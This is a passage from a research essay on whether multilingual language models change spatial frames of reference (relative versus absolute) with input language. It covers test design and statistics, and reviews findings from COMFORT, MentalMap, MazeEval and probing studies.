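If the model writes "to the left" equally often in both languages, switching languages has not changed how it usually describes space, so there is less reason to expect a difference on the rotation item. If its descriptions differ, the rotation item can show whether the difference goes beyond wording.

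### The ambiguous item

The scene uses three blocks marked A, B and C, because blocks have no front that could support an intrinsic answer. They stand in a row from north to south, and a person faces them looking east. North is then on the person's left, so the row reads A, B, C from left to right. One possible prompt is:

> A person stands facing east at a table with three blocks in a row. Block A is nearest the person's left hand, at the north end, block B is in the middle, and block C is nearest the right hand, at the south end. The person turns around and walks to a second table, now facing west. This table has three marked spots in a row. Spot P is nearest the person's left hand, at the south end, spot Q is in the middle, and spot R is nearest the right hand, at the north end. The person sets up the blocks the same way as before. Which block goes on each spot?

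The model answers only with letters, so it never has to write "left" or "north".

| Answer | Spot P (left, south) | Spot Q (middle) | Spot R (right, north) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | A | B | C |
| Absolute | C | B | A |

Three blocks can stand in six orders. One matches the relative answer, one matches the absolute answer, and four fit neither frame. A random guess has a one in six chance of matching each answer. Majid and colleagues counted answers that fitted neither frame as "untypable", and a test for models needs the same category. A model that tracks only which block was in the middle could still give the relative or the absolute answer, so this item cannot detect such a model.

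"Nearest the person's left hand" is clumsy but safer than "to the left of B". *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways speakers use a viewer's directions to assign front, back, left and right to an object without a front, such as a ball. English speakers reverse front and back but keep left and right. Hausa speakers keep both pairs unchanged, and Tamil speakers reverse both. A literal Tamil translation of "to the left of the ball" could therefore put the cup on the wrong side, while a phrase about the person's hands does not depend on this convention.

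The prompt should also state which way the person is facing. In *Cardinal direction judgment based on the integration of spatial reference frames* (2023), Mandarin speakers associated front with north and left with west. Mongolian speakers sometimes did the same and sometimes associated front with south and left with east. If the prompt leaves out the direction, a model may assume a different one in each language. Using all four compass points as starting directions keeps any one association from deciding the result.

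The order of the letters can also bias the results. A model that pairs the blocks with the spots in the order the prompt lists them will answer A, B, C, which looks relative. If half of the prompts describe spot R first and spot P last, the same shortcut produces the absolute answer in those prompts, so it favors neither frame overall. The researcher should also alternate whether the hand or the compass direction comes first in each sentence.

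Models that accept images can choose among six numbered pictures of the second table. The pictures need varied orientations because a model might otherwise match images by their left edges without taking the person in the scene into account.

### Comprehension controls

An answer to the ambiguous item is hard to interpret unless the model could also have given the other answer. Models do not understand all languages equally well, as *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) argues. In *MazeEval* (2025), the largest mazes most models could solve were three to four sizes smaller when the instructions were in Icelandic instead of English. A model with the same weakness might fail to understand compass directions in one language, use left and right instead, and appear to prefer the relative frame.

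Each ambiguous item therefore needs two companion versions that specify the frame of reference. One ends "The person puts each block on the same side of their body as before", and the only right answer is A, B, C on spots P, Q and R. The other ends "The person puts each block at the same compass end as before", and the right answer is C, B, A. *FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025), an English benchmark on frames of reference, pairs items in a similar way. Its ambiguous set includes sentences such as "A cat is to the right of the cow", and a second set adds "from the cow's perspective" or "from my perspective".

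A rotation test has to add its own absolute control. FoREST covers only relative and intrinsic readings, and Lee and colleagues left out the absolute frame because north and south are rarely ambiguous. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to generate many questions about compass directions from templates, with answers fixed in advance. A question written this way could ask, for instance, which direction is on someone's right when they face west (the answer is north).

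A third control leaves out the rotation, like the practice trials given to human participants. None of the controls should be yes-or-no questions, because language models lean toward "yes", as Lee and colleagues note.

A researcher might require 90 percent correct on both frame controls in each language before interpreting the ambiguous answers. The exact cutoff is arbitrary and matters less than a large gap between the two controls. If a model gets 98 percent of the relative controls and 65 percent of the absolute ones right in Tamil, it may give relative answers to the ambiguous item because it handles the absolute frame poorly, not because it prefers the relative one.

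Native speakers should answer the same written items as the model, because published rotation results come from people looking at real objects. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, collected 6,400 responses from 320 native speakers as a baseline for how English and Chinese speakers use words like "this" and "that". The baseline in MentalMap is far smaller, with as few as three people per language. They got none of the viewpoint questions right in any language when working from text without taking notes. Items should be short enough for people to solve, or the human baseline will mainly measure how well people can keep the text in mind.

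### Crossing language with landmarks and places

Small cues changed people's answers in the duck experiments, and they may do the same to a model. A test can control for this by varying the cues independently of the language. In the worked item, a lamp could stand at the end nearest the person's left hand on both tables, which supports the answer A, B, C, or at the north end of both tables, which supports C, B, A. A third version has no lamp.

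The place named in the story is another cue. A Tamil prompt may suggest Tamil Nadu even if it names no place, and a story set in Chennai might change the answers in any language. Each scene should appear with no place, with a place where people speak Tamil, and with a place where people speak English. Several places of each kind are best, since people in one city can have unusual habits, as they do in Manhattan. People's names carry similar associations, so the prompt above uses only "a person".

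Two languages, three lamp conditions and three place conditions make 18 combinations. With 40 scenes and five wordings of each, a model answers 200 ambiguous items per combination, or 3,600 in all. The researcher estimates the language effect by comparing English and Tamil within the same lamp and place conditions. If setting stories in Chennai increases the number of absolute answers by about the same amount in both languages, the increase comes from the place and need not involve the language.

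The lamp also provides a useful yardstick. A six-point difference between languages looks modest if moving the lamp changes the answers by 50 points.

A smaller set of items should use a quarter-turn, as Levinson and colleagues did with the ducks, to distinguish a model that follows the lamp from one that tracks north. The person first faces east and then north, and the second table has spots running both across and away from the person. If the lamp is on the person's left, "A nearest the lamp" now means a row across the table, while "A at the north end" means a line leading away from the person.

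Even a fully crossed design cannot separate a language from everything the model associates with it. For example, *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) cites evidence that models give more individualist or more collectivist answers depending on the prompt language. But that alone would not explain a change of frame well, because Majid and colleagues classed all the communities in their table except English and Dutch speakers as collectivist, including Japanese speakers, who prefer the relative frame.

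### Making the prompts equivalent across languages

Parallel prompts must have the same meaning without reading like translations. For MentalMap, professional translators translated English templates, and separate native speakers reviewed the results. Pan and colleagues told the reviewers to rewrite anything that read unnaturally, not just approve or reject it. Reviewers who can only approve or reject tend to let through sentences that are correct but unnatural, and a model may respond to the odd phrasing.

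In back-translation, someone who has not seen the original translates the translated prompt back into English. This catches missing facts and swapped directions. It would probably miss the Tamil problem with "to the left of the ball", because the phrase would translate back into the expected English even if Tamil speakers picture a different scene. A better check is to give native speakers the text and three real blocks and ask them to build the row.

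"The same way as before" is the hardest phrase to translate, because one language may use a verb that suggests copying the view and another a verb that suggests restoring the objects to their places. Native speakers should write at least five versions of each prompt, and the researcher should report the results for each version. If the share of absolute answers ranges from 15 to 45 percent across the Tamil versions alone, a 12-point difference between Tamil and English could easily come from the choice of wording.

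*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) instead constructs its spatial tasks separately in English, Chinese and Arabic, matching the computation each task requires. These prompts may sound more natural, but they can differ in unintended ways. They work well as a second set for checking whether a finding depends on translated sentences.

Mixed-language prompts help to show where an effect arises. The researcher gives the scene in English and the final instruction in Tamil, then the reverse. If the absolute answers follow the language of the instruction, the effect probably comes from how the model interprets "the same way". If they follow the language of the scene, the language of the description has affected what the model carries forward. The language of the answer could also affect the result, but in this test the model answers only with letters, whatever the language of the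 prompt.

The last control removes as much ordinary language as possible. A structured-text version could list each block's position as a pair of coordinates, along with the person's position and facing direction. A model that solves the controls in this form but fails them in Tamil has trouble with the Tamil, while one that fails both has trouble with rotation itself.

However, the format of a spatial description can affect how well a model performs. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, gave Llama models the same five-by-five grid as coordinates, as a drawn grid and as prose, and asked them to move toward a goal. A model with 8 billion parameters (learned weights) succeeded in 66 percent of trials when the coordinates came in a standard data format, and in 30 percent with the best format that did not use coordinates. In a rotation test, coordinates tied to the room are also already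 a kind of absolute frame, so the structured version is best for checking competence. To test preferences as well, a researcher would need to compare it with a second version whose coordinates are centered on the person.

### Running the test with and without written reasoning

The test should present each item twice, once asking for an immediate answer and once asking the model to write out its reasoning first, because reasoning can change which frame a model chooses as well as how often it is right. In FoREST, Premsri and Kordjamshidi gave GPT-4o ambiguous descriptions and asked where an animal or object was from the camera's viewpoint. For reference objects such as a cow, GPT-4o took the relative reading 69.0 percent of the time when the prompt included worked examples, and 41.5 percent when those examples also contained reasoning.

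Asking for step-by-step reasoning also has mixed effects on accuracy. It helped one of the models that Pan and colleagues tested on viewpoint questions and hurt another. Reasoning can also break the answer format. On tasks that required structured output, the share of valid answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, dropped from 70.4 to 7.3 percent. Malformed answers need their own category, or a researcher might count them as spatial errors.

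The language a model reasons in is another variable. If a model reasons in English about a Tamil prompt, its final choice may reflect its own English description of the scene. The researcher should record the reasoning language and run a version that requires reasoning in Tamil. With many current models, the reasoning is partly hidden and cannot be turned off completely, so the best available comparison is between low and high reasoning settings.

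Having the model answer without written reasoning is the closest equivalent to having a person do the task while repeating numbers aloud, because the model doesn't write itself a description. The match is loose because the prompt is still in words.

### From counts to a difference between languages

Suppose a model gives 30 percent absolute answers in Tamil and 18 percent in English, with 200 classifiable answers in each language. These numbers are invented. The gap is 12 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary between repeated samples, is

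√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 4 to 20 points. Zero lies outside it, which suggests a real difference, but the difference could be small or quite large.

This calculation assumes that the 200 answers are independent, but they aren't, because they come from 40 scenes with five wordings each. A scene that elicits absolute answers in one wording will probably do so in the other four. If the correlation between answers to the same scene is 0.5, the usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 200 answers carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. The interval then runs from about −2 to 26 points, which includes zero.

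Using the same 40 scenes in both languages can recover some of the lost precision. If a scene raises the rate of absolute answers in English and Tamil alike, its effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one language's rate from the other's. The simplest way to allow for this is to resample whole scenes thousands of times, keeping each scene's languages and wordings together, and take the middle 95 percent of the resulting gaps. Running an identical prompt again adds much less information than a new scene, and normally adds none under deterministic decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token.

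Unclassifiable answers can also distort the gap. If guesses are spread evenly across the six orders, each frame gets one guess for every four that fit neither. Suppose the 200 classifiable Tamil answers, 60 absolute and 140 relative, came from 280 attempts, and the other 80 fitted neither frame. Then about 20 of the answers in each frame were probably guesses. Removing them leaves 40 absolute answers out of 160, or 25 percent. If English had no unclassifiable answers, the gap shrinks from 12 points to 7. Real guesses are seldom spread so evenly, so this correction is better used as a warning about possible distortion than as a final estimate.

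With 18 combinations and two reasoning settings, a few gaps will look significant by chance, so the researcher should choose the main comparison in advance, for example English against Tamil without a lamp or a named place.

### Which results would support which hypothesis

Every pattern in the table assumes that the model's own descriptions differ between the languages, or that its speakers' documented preferences do.

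| Hypothesis | Supporting pattern |
|---|---|
| One shared model | The model passes both frame controls in every language and in mixed-language prompts; its ambiguous answers barely change with the input language, but change with the lamp |
| One shared but English-centered model | The controls mostly carry over, but errors in other languages lean toward English conventions more often than chance would predict |
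| Shared middle layers with language-specific stores of facts and habits | The model passes both controls in every language, but its ambiguous answers follow each language's habits, even with the place held constant |
| Largely separate models | The model can use a frame in one language and not in another, although it knows the direction words in both; mixed-language prompts cause many more errors than prompts in either language alone |

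The English-centered hypothesis is the hardest to test with left and right, because many of the languages with the most text also favor the relative frame. Front and back offer a clearer contrast, because "in front of the ball" in Hausa traditionally refers to the far side of the ball, which an English speaker would call "behind". If a model chooses the near side in Hausa, but chooses the far side for the same scene when the prompt explains the Hausa convention, it is probably using an English-like default. This would not show that its internal states are centered on English, since the default could come from text translated into Hausa.

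Mixed-language controls, in which a model has to use an English description to carry out a Tamil instruction, provide some of the best behavioral evidence against largely separate world models. Success shows that some information crosses between the languages, but not whether the model uses one shared representation or something like translation. Copying activations between runs on the same scenes can test that more directly.

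A gap between languages means little if the model fails a frame control in one of them, if most of its answers fit neither frame, or if only one wording produces the gap. Results are also uninformative if the model gives relative answers 99 percent of the time in every condition, including with the lamp at the north end. The item is then not ambiguous for that model, so the researcher needs a weaker cue or a different instruction.

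To show that two languages produce the same behavior, the researcher has to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. It is not enough for the interval to include zero. With a margin of 5 percentage points and about 25 percent absolute answers in both languages, meeting this standard takes roughly 580 independent answers per language, even if the observed gap is exactly zero.

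## What spatial tests of multilingual models have found

A model has a deficit in a language if it does a task worse in that language than in English. It shows a difference if it can use every frame of reference in both languages but defaults to a different one in each. Only a difference would resemble the result from people, because Tzeltal and Dutch speakers both remembered the row of animals but rebuilt it differently. Most spatial tests of multilingual models use questions with one right answer, which can reveal a deficit but not a difference.

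### Which side of a ball is its front

English, Tamil and Hausa speakers differ in how they apply their own front, back, left and right to a ball, and Lee and colleagues describe three conventions for doing so. Under the translated convention, speakers keep their own directions, so the ball's front is its far side. Under the rotated convention, they turn the directions halfway around, as if the ball were a person facing them, so its front is the near side and its left is on the viewer's right. Under the reflected convention, they swap only front and back, so the ball's front is the near side but its left stays on the viewer's left.

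| Convention | Language that prefers it | Cup between viewer and ball | Cup on the viewer's right of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected | English | "in front of the ball" | "to the right of the ball" |
| Rotated | Tamil | "in front of the ball" | "to the left of the ball" |
| Translated | Hausa | "behind the ball" | "to the right of the ball" |

English and Tamil therefore disagree only about left and right, and English and Hausa only about front and back. These preferences are not absolute. For example, Hausa speakers can also use "front" in the English way, though they favor it less and may find it confusing.

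### GPT-4o in 109 languages

Lee and colleagues built a test called COMFORT around these conventions. It pairs computer-generated pictures with yes-or-no questions about whether a moving ball is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another object. In one set of pictures, a red ball moves around a blue one in 36 steps of 10 degrees. In the other, a basketball moves around an object with a clear front, such as a car, a horse or a laptop, while a woman stands nearby.

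The scoring allows for the fact that "left" fades gradually into "in front". Let θ be the angle between the direction that a word picks out under some convention and the ball's actual direction. The ideal strength of a "yes" is

λ(θ) = (cos θ + 1) / 2,

which is 1 when the ball is exactly where the word says, 0.5 at a right angle and 0 on the opposite side. For the model's answer, Lee and colleagues take the probability of "yes" as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then rescale these shares so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which offsets the model's tendency to say "yes". The error is the root mean square of the gap between the rescaled answers and λ, multiplied by 100. A perfect fit scores 0, and random answers score about 46.

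λ depends on the convention, so the same answers can be scored against all three. On the English questions about two balls, GPT-4o had an error of 27.4 under the reflected convention, 49.7 under the translated and 55.5 under the rotated. Five of the other eight models also fitted the reflected convention best, and the remaining three fitted no convention clearly better than the others.

In the multilingual part of their study, Lee and colleagues tested only GPT-4o. They started with 132 languages and translated the questions with Google's translation service. They then dropped 23 languages because the translation failed a back-translation check or the model would not answer "yes" or "no". The remaining 109 therefore lean toward languages that current software handles well, and exclude Telugu, Malayalam, Yoruba and Dhivehi. The questions did not mention a viewpoint, and the pictures showed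 the ball in only four positions.

In nearly all 109 languages, a relative frame fitted GPT-4o's answers best. In the exceptions, including Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic, the answers were close to random. Tamil and Hausa are the most informative cases because their speakers prefer conventions other than the English one. The last two columns of the table are differences between the published errors. The rotated and reflected conventions disagree only about left and right, so the first difference measures how much better the English convention fitted the model's answers on that axis. The second measures the same for front and back.

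| Language of the question | Reflected | Rotated | Translated | Rotated minus reflected (left–right) | Translated minus reflected (front–back) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 57.3 | 53.7 | 21.5 | 17.9 |
| Tamil | 40.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| Hausa | 41.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 15.1 | 12.0 |

The English convention fits GPT-4o's answers best in all three languages, so the model did not adopt the preferences of Tamil and Hausa speakers. The fit is weaker in Tamil and Hausa than in English. GPT-4o may have answered more erratically in those languages or sometimes followed the local convention.

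The last two columns help distinguish these explanations. Tamil departs from English on left and right, so if Tamil questions had pulled the model toward the Tamil convention, the left–right difference should have shrunk more than the front–back one. Instead, it shrank by 31 percent and the front–back difference by 40 percent. In Hausa, which departs from English on front and back, the two differences shrank by 30 and 33 percent. Both differences therefore shrank by roughly a third, whether or not the local convention differed from English on that axis. The model seems to have kept its English-like default and performed worse in both languages, although the scores have no error margins and differences of a few points could be noise.

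The deficit does not closely follow the amount of training text. The reflected error was 34.3 in Somali and 33.5 in Swedish, both slightly lower than in English.

### What could make the answers look English

Lee and colleagues conclude that English spatial conventions may dominate those of other languages in such models. They suspect the training data is the cause, because developers often machine-translate English captions into other languages. The translated captions would pair Hausa words with pictures according to the English convention.

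Several features of the experiment weaken this conclusion, most seriously the choice of pictures. The multilingual questions used the pictures of cars, horses and laptops, which have fronts, instead of the pictures of two balls. The experiment compared GPT-4o's answers with the preferences linguists recorded for Tamil and Hausa, but those preferences are for objects without a front. Speakers looking at a car might use the car's own front instead, and no Tamil or Hausa speakers answered questions about these pictures.

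The questions were also machine-translated from English, so their wording may have reflected English usage. COMFORT has no version that explains the Hausa convention and asks the model to follow it, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o was unable to use the convention or merely did not choose it. Inability is a real possibility, because when English questions named a viewpoint, GPT-4o answered 78.3 percent correctly from the camera's position but did little better than guessing from the car's or the woman's.

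Images may favor the relative frame of reference. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *AlloEgo-VLM* that general vision-language models (models that take both images and text) default to the observer's viewpoint. When asked for the plant to the right of a sofa that faces the camera, such a model uses the right side of the image, although the sofa's own right is on the other side. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that this happens because people usually look at web images on a screen and describe them from where they sit. This could explain why models prefer the relative frame in nearly every language, without English playing any special role. It does not explain why the model prefers the near side as the "front" in Hausa, so the English-like front-back default remains the better evidence for English influence.

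COMFORT's ambiguous questions can be answered using more than one frame of reference, so the test can show whether a model chooses different frames in different languages, as well as whether it performs worse in some of them. GPT-4o's defaults were almost the same across languages. However, COMFORT does not include the absolute frame, so it could not have detected the contrast between Tzeltal and Dutch speakers.

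### MentalMap and the drop at viewpoint questions

MentalMap, a text-only benchmark by Pan and colleagues, covers English, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Arabic, Thai and German. Its scenes come from 100 simulated houses. Thirteen models each answered about 47,500 questions at six levels. The first level covers single stated facts about objects, the second covers relations to one object, and the third covers relations among several. The fourth requires a change of viewpoint, such as converting a direction from the perspective of a person in the room into a compass direction. The fifth requires working out what has changed after a series of actions, and the sixth requires describing the whole scene as a structured list of objects and their containers.

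Scores fall sharply at the viewpoint level and partly recover afterwards. Pan and colleagues report that whenever a model got more than 40 percent of single-fact questions right in a language, it scored less than half as well on viewpoint questions in that language. Their tables show that this pattern is very common but not universal, with three exceptions among roughly 60 combinations of model and language. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.4 percent on facts and 29.4 percent on viewpoint in Korean, Gemma-2-9B scored 42.4 and 25.9 percent in German, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash narrowly missed the less-than-half criterion in Arabic. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were not tested on the fact questions, so the claim cannot be checked for them.

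The benchmark also includes a control condition in which structured data replaces ordinary sentences. Two of the stronger models show why it is useful.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: facts | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: viewpoint | Qwen2.5-32B: facts | Qwen2.5-32B: viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.2% | 26.4% | 86.8% | 14.7% |
| Mandarin | 84.0% | 27.8% | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| German | 54.5% | 16.8% | 52.3% | 9.9% |
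| Arabic | 45.5% | 23.1% | 47.2% | 10.2% |
| Structured data | 94.7% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 9.7% |

On questions about single facts, both models do about half as well in Arabic as in English, and nearly perfectly with structured data. Their deficit in Arabic affects even information that the text states outright. Structured data does not help on viewpoint questions, where scores are low everywhere because the main difficulty is the task rather than the language.

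Some of that difficulty comes from having to answer without reasoning first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on English viewpoint questions rose from 10.2 to 42.7 percent when the prompt asked it to reason before answering. Pan and colleagues did not test models built for long reasoning, so the drop may be much smaller in models that reason by default.

### When a gap between languages is not about space

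Individual tasks in MentalMap show much larger gaps between languages than the averages do. Falcon3-10B correctly converted a person's view into compass directions in 41.1 percent of English items and in none of the items in the seven other languages. Yet it answered questions about relations to a single object almost equally well in English and Spanish (74.6 and 74.0 percent). The first result could suggest largely separate world models, since the model seems to have a skill in English that it lacks in the other languages.

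A score of exactly zero is suspicious, because guessing among the few compass directions would produce some right answers. The model more likely answered in a form that the scoring did not accept, such as English, or misread the instruction in the same way every time.

A yes-or-no task about rotation gives a clearer example. SmolLM2-1.7B, a very small model that struggled even with single facts, got 100 percent of these items right in Arabic and Thai and none right in English. Most likely, nearly all the items had the same right answer and the model gave one fixed reply in each language, since it is unlikely to have understood rotation only in Arabic and Thai. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 90.0 percent in English and at most 3.3 percent in six of the other seven languages. Such results don't show a spatial deficit or a different frame of reference. A test with equal numbers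 of "yes" and "no" answers would reveal the fixed replies.

The viewpoint average combines this task with four others, so comparisons between languages are hard to interpret. GPT-4o averaged 36.0 percent in Arabic and 32.4 percent in English, partly because it did better on the yes-or-no task in Arabic.

Pan and colleagues also grouped the languages by how the models' scores varied across them. English, Spanish and German formed one group, Mandarin, Japanese and Korean another, and Arabic and Thai a third. They attribute the grouping to how well the training data covers each script. But the groups match their questionable frame labels just as well (relative for the first group, intrinsic for the second, absolute for Arabic and mixed for Thai), so the study's design cannot distinguish an effect of script coverage from an effect of spatial frame.

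Pan and colleagues wrote each spatial relation in MentalMap in all three frames of reference, as in "to my left", "to the north" and "in front of the toaster". They report the templates but not the scores for each frame, which would show whether a model handles "north" better in Arabic than in English. The published results can therefore show where a model does poorly, but not whether it handles the frames differently across languages.

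Pan and colleagues' small human baseline cannot show whether people's performance on viewpoint items differs between languages, because everyone scored zero on them. They infer that text overloads working memory regardless of language, but they deliberately favored harder items in the sample and counted skipped items as wrong. Working memory is a reasonable explanation for the human scores, but models can attend to the whole text while answering, so their low scores may have a different cause.

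### Mazes in English and Icelandic

*MazeEval* gives a cleaner comparison, because the models solved identical mazes in both languages. At each step, the model received its coordinates, the goal's position, the distance to the wall in each compass direction and a record of where it had been. It then called a function to move north, south, east or west. The test used five mazes at each size from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15, and a run failed if the model visited one cell ten times or used too many moves.

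The table gives the largest size at which each model solved at least one maze.

| Model | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15 or more | 15 or more |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 8 |

An eighth model, GPT-4o-mini, solved no mazes in either language. *MazeEval* describes a loss of three to four maze sizes as typical, but only three of the eight models lost that much. Pooled over all models, the advantage for English was statistically significant (p < 0.001) and medium-sized, but no single model's gap remained significant after correction for testing eight models.

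Every failure came from going around in loops. When the models succeeded, they took similarly direct routes in both languages. This suggests that they navigated in much the same way in Icelandic but lost track sooner, though the successful runs on large mazes were probably the easier ones.

*MazeEval* concludes that spatial reasoning in language models emerges from linguistic patterns rather than a language-independent mechanism. The results for o3 count against such a general conclusion, because it solved a 30 × 30 maze and failed a 40 × 40 maze in both English and Icelandic. The other models did worse in Icelandic, which could mean either that they have a separate, weaker navigation skill in that language or that they use one shared skill but process Icelandic input less well. Both versions of the task use compass directions throughout, so the test can show whether a model navigates worse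 in one language, but not whether it would choose a different spatial frame of reference.

### Pointing words and case endings

Besides words such as "left", "right" and "north", spatial language includes deictic expressions such as "this", "that" and "here", whose meaning depends on where the speaker is. *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) extends the testing of vision-language models, which accept images, to these expressions.

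Demonstratives suit a search for differences because two speakers can reasonably choose different ones for the same cup. Languages also divide space differently. English has "this" and "that", while Japanese has three forms, roughly for things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both. A model could therefore produce all the forms and still place the boundaries between them where English speakers would. Detecting this requires the distribution of native speakers' choices rather than a single answer key, so the baseline that Wang, Chersoni and Huang collected for English and Chinese is valuable. Such a result would show how a model handles distance from the speaker and who is being addressed, but not whether it tends to use a relative or an absolute frame.

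*Where the Cat Sat* (Inostroza, Vylomova and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on how Spanish, Basque and Chinese sentences express location. The models had to identify the object being located, the object used as its reference point, the verb, and the words or endings that mark the relation. They generally identified the two objects accurately but had trouble classifying relations of contact or containment and relations of direction. They did worst on Basque case endings, with accuracy as low as 15.3 percent. Basque attaches an ending to the noun where English uses a preposition, as in *etxean*, "in the house".

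This is a deficit in analyzing sentences, but may not be one in understanding them. Many fluent Basque speakers could not label the ending either, but they understand that the cat is in the house. A model that fails to mark "-an" as the spatial element might still answer correctly when asked where the cat is. Conversely, Inostroza and colleagues point out that identifying the parts of a sentence does not guarantee spatial understanding. Both points are reasons to test the two abilities separately.

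### How close these tests come to a rotation test

MentalMap, COMFORT and MazeEval cannot show whether a model switches between left–right and compass directions when the input language changes. A test of this needs a turn and a question that can be answered in either system. MentalMap includes turns, but its rotation items have only one right answer. COMFORT asks ambiguous questions, but it has no turn and no answer in compass directions. MazeEval has neither a turn nor an ambiguous question.

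The age and size of the models also limit these results. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and most of the MentalMap models are small or built for speed. The deficits are the findings most likely to be out of date, since o3 showed none in Icelandic in 2025. An English-like default could last longer, because a model can understand Hausa perfectly and still call the near side of a ball its front, as English speakers do.

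Researchers could test for that default again with COMFORT's existing pictures of two balls, which are the right scenes for the Tamil and Hausa conventions. Native speakers could write the questions and answer them as a baseline. A second version of the questions could state the local convention outright, which would help show whether a model merely defaults to another convention or can't apply the local one.

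## Comparing a model's internal representations across languages

GPT-4o treated the near side of an object as its front in both Hausa and English, but its answers cannot show whether the two questions produced the same internal state. Testing this requires recording activations, which outside researchers can do only when a model's weights are public. Most published comparisons therefore cover open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

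### Similar activations for translated sentences

The simplest comparison asks whether a sentence and its translation produce similar activations. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, ran matching exam questions through several models in English and five other languages. Translations rarely have the same number of tokens, so they averaged the activations over each prompt and compared the averages, a and b, by cosine similarity:

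cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the middle layers of Bloom-7.1B, an open multilingual model, similarity to English was 0.97 to 0.99. In Qwen-3-32B it was near 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. In Bloom's last layers, similarity fell as low as 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi.

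Without a baseline, it is hard to tell how strongly the high middle-layer figures support a shared world model. Activations at any one layer tend to have a large component in common, and exam questions share a layout, so two unrelated questions might also score 0.9. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, gives an extreme example from a different field. Training a small language model to match recordings of human brain activity raised a similarity score from 0.10 to 0.34, but training it on targets with no connection to the sentences still raised the score to as much as 0.31.

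A high average similarity can also hide an important difference in meaning. "The cup is north of the plate" and "The cup is south of the plate" differ by one word, and their averaged activations are probably almost identical. A more useful test is whether the French translation of the first sentence is closer to the first sentence than to the second. Similarity also doesn't imply understanding. Bloom answered only 15.8 percent of the exam questions correctly, fewer than someone guessing among four options would on average.

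### Probes trained in one language and tested in another

A probe tests for a single property, such as the cup's bearing. Suppose the bearing can be north, east, south or west, so that guessing gives 25 percent. A probe fitted on English activations reads new English scenes with 85 percent accuracy and Tamil scenes with 70 percent. These numbers are invented. Measured from chance, the share of the readable information that carries over is

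(70 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 45 / 60 = 75 percent.

The share of above-chance accuracy that an English probe keeps on Tamil is not a measure of the quantity of information shared, and it depends on what the Tamil activations contain. Suppose the English probe reaches 70 percent on Tamil, where chance is 25 percent, and a probe fitted and tested on Tamil reaches only 72 percent. The English probe then recovers (70 − 25) / (72 − 25), or about 96 percent, of the Tamil probe's above-chance accuracy. In that case, the drop in accuracy from English to Tamil comes from a weaker Tamil representation rather than a separate one. Researchers therefore need the accuracy of a probe fitted and tested in the same language, for both languages.

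In his main experiment, Rahbar trained a probe for each of 17 languages to tell grammatical from ungrammatical verb agreement, using XGLM-1.7B, and tested each probe on the other 16. Accuracy fell as the grammars of the two languages grew more different (r = −0.66), as one would expect if the model shares less between distant languages. But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five languages most distant from the rest, did no better than guessing even in their own languages. Without these four languages, the correlation weakened to −0.47, with a 95 percent interval from −0.77 to 0.18. Dropping distant languages would weaken the correlation even if their probes had worked, so we can't tell from these data how much of the trend comes from the model and how much from bad probes.

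A large number of language pairs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Seventeen languages form 272 ordered pairs, but each language appears in 32 of them, so the pairs are not independent. A related trend in Rahbar's data had p = 0.0006 when the unit of analysis was the language pair and p = 0.155 when it was the individual language.

The choice of layer can strongly affect how language-specific a model's representations appear. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, trained probes to predict the difficulty of about 4,000 competition mathematics problems in 21 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty averaged 0.822 within a language and 0.783 across languages. Probes worked best at around layer 30 when tested on the language they were trained on, and at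 around layer 16 when tested on another. Probes applied to a new language keep about 97 percent of their within-language correlation at the earlier layers, but about 74 percent at the later ones. The model's estimates of difficulty would therefore seem much more language-specific from layer 30 alone than from layer 16. However, numerals and equations look much the same in all 21 languages, so part of the transfer may come from the notation.

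### Reading direction and location

For the rotation scenes, a researcher could fit one probe for compass bearings and another for sides of the person's body. Both probes could reasonably use activations at the last token of the description, since the model has processed the whole scene by then. The training set must exclude every translation of a test scene, or the probe may identify the scene itself.

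The best direction to probe for is one that the text doesn't state. For example, the text might say only that the cup is north of the plate and that the person faces west, while the probe looks for "right". If the scenes use every combination of bearing and facing direction equally often, no weighted sum of the stated bearing and facing direction gives the correct side in all of them. So if a probe can reliably detect "right", the model has computed it. The reverse test states the side and the facing direction and probes for the bearing.

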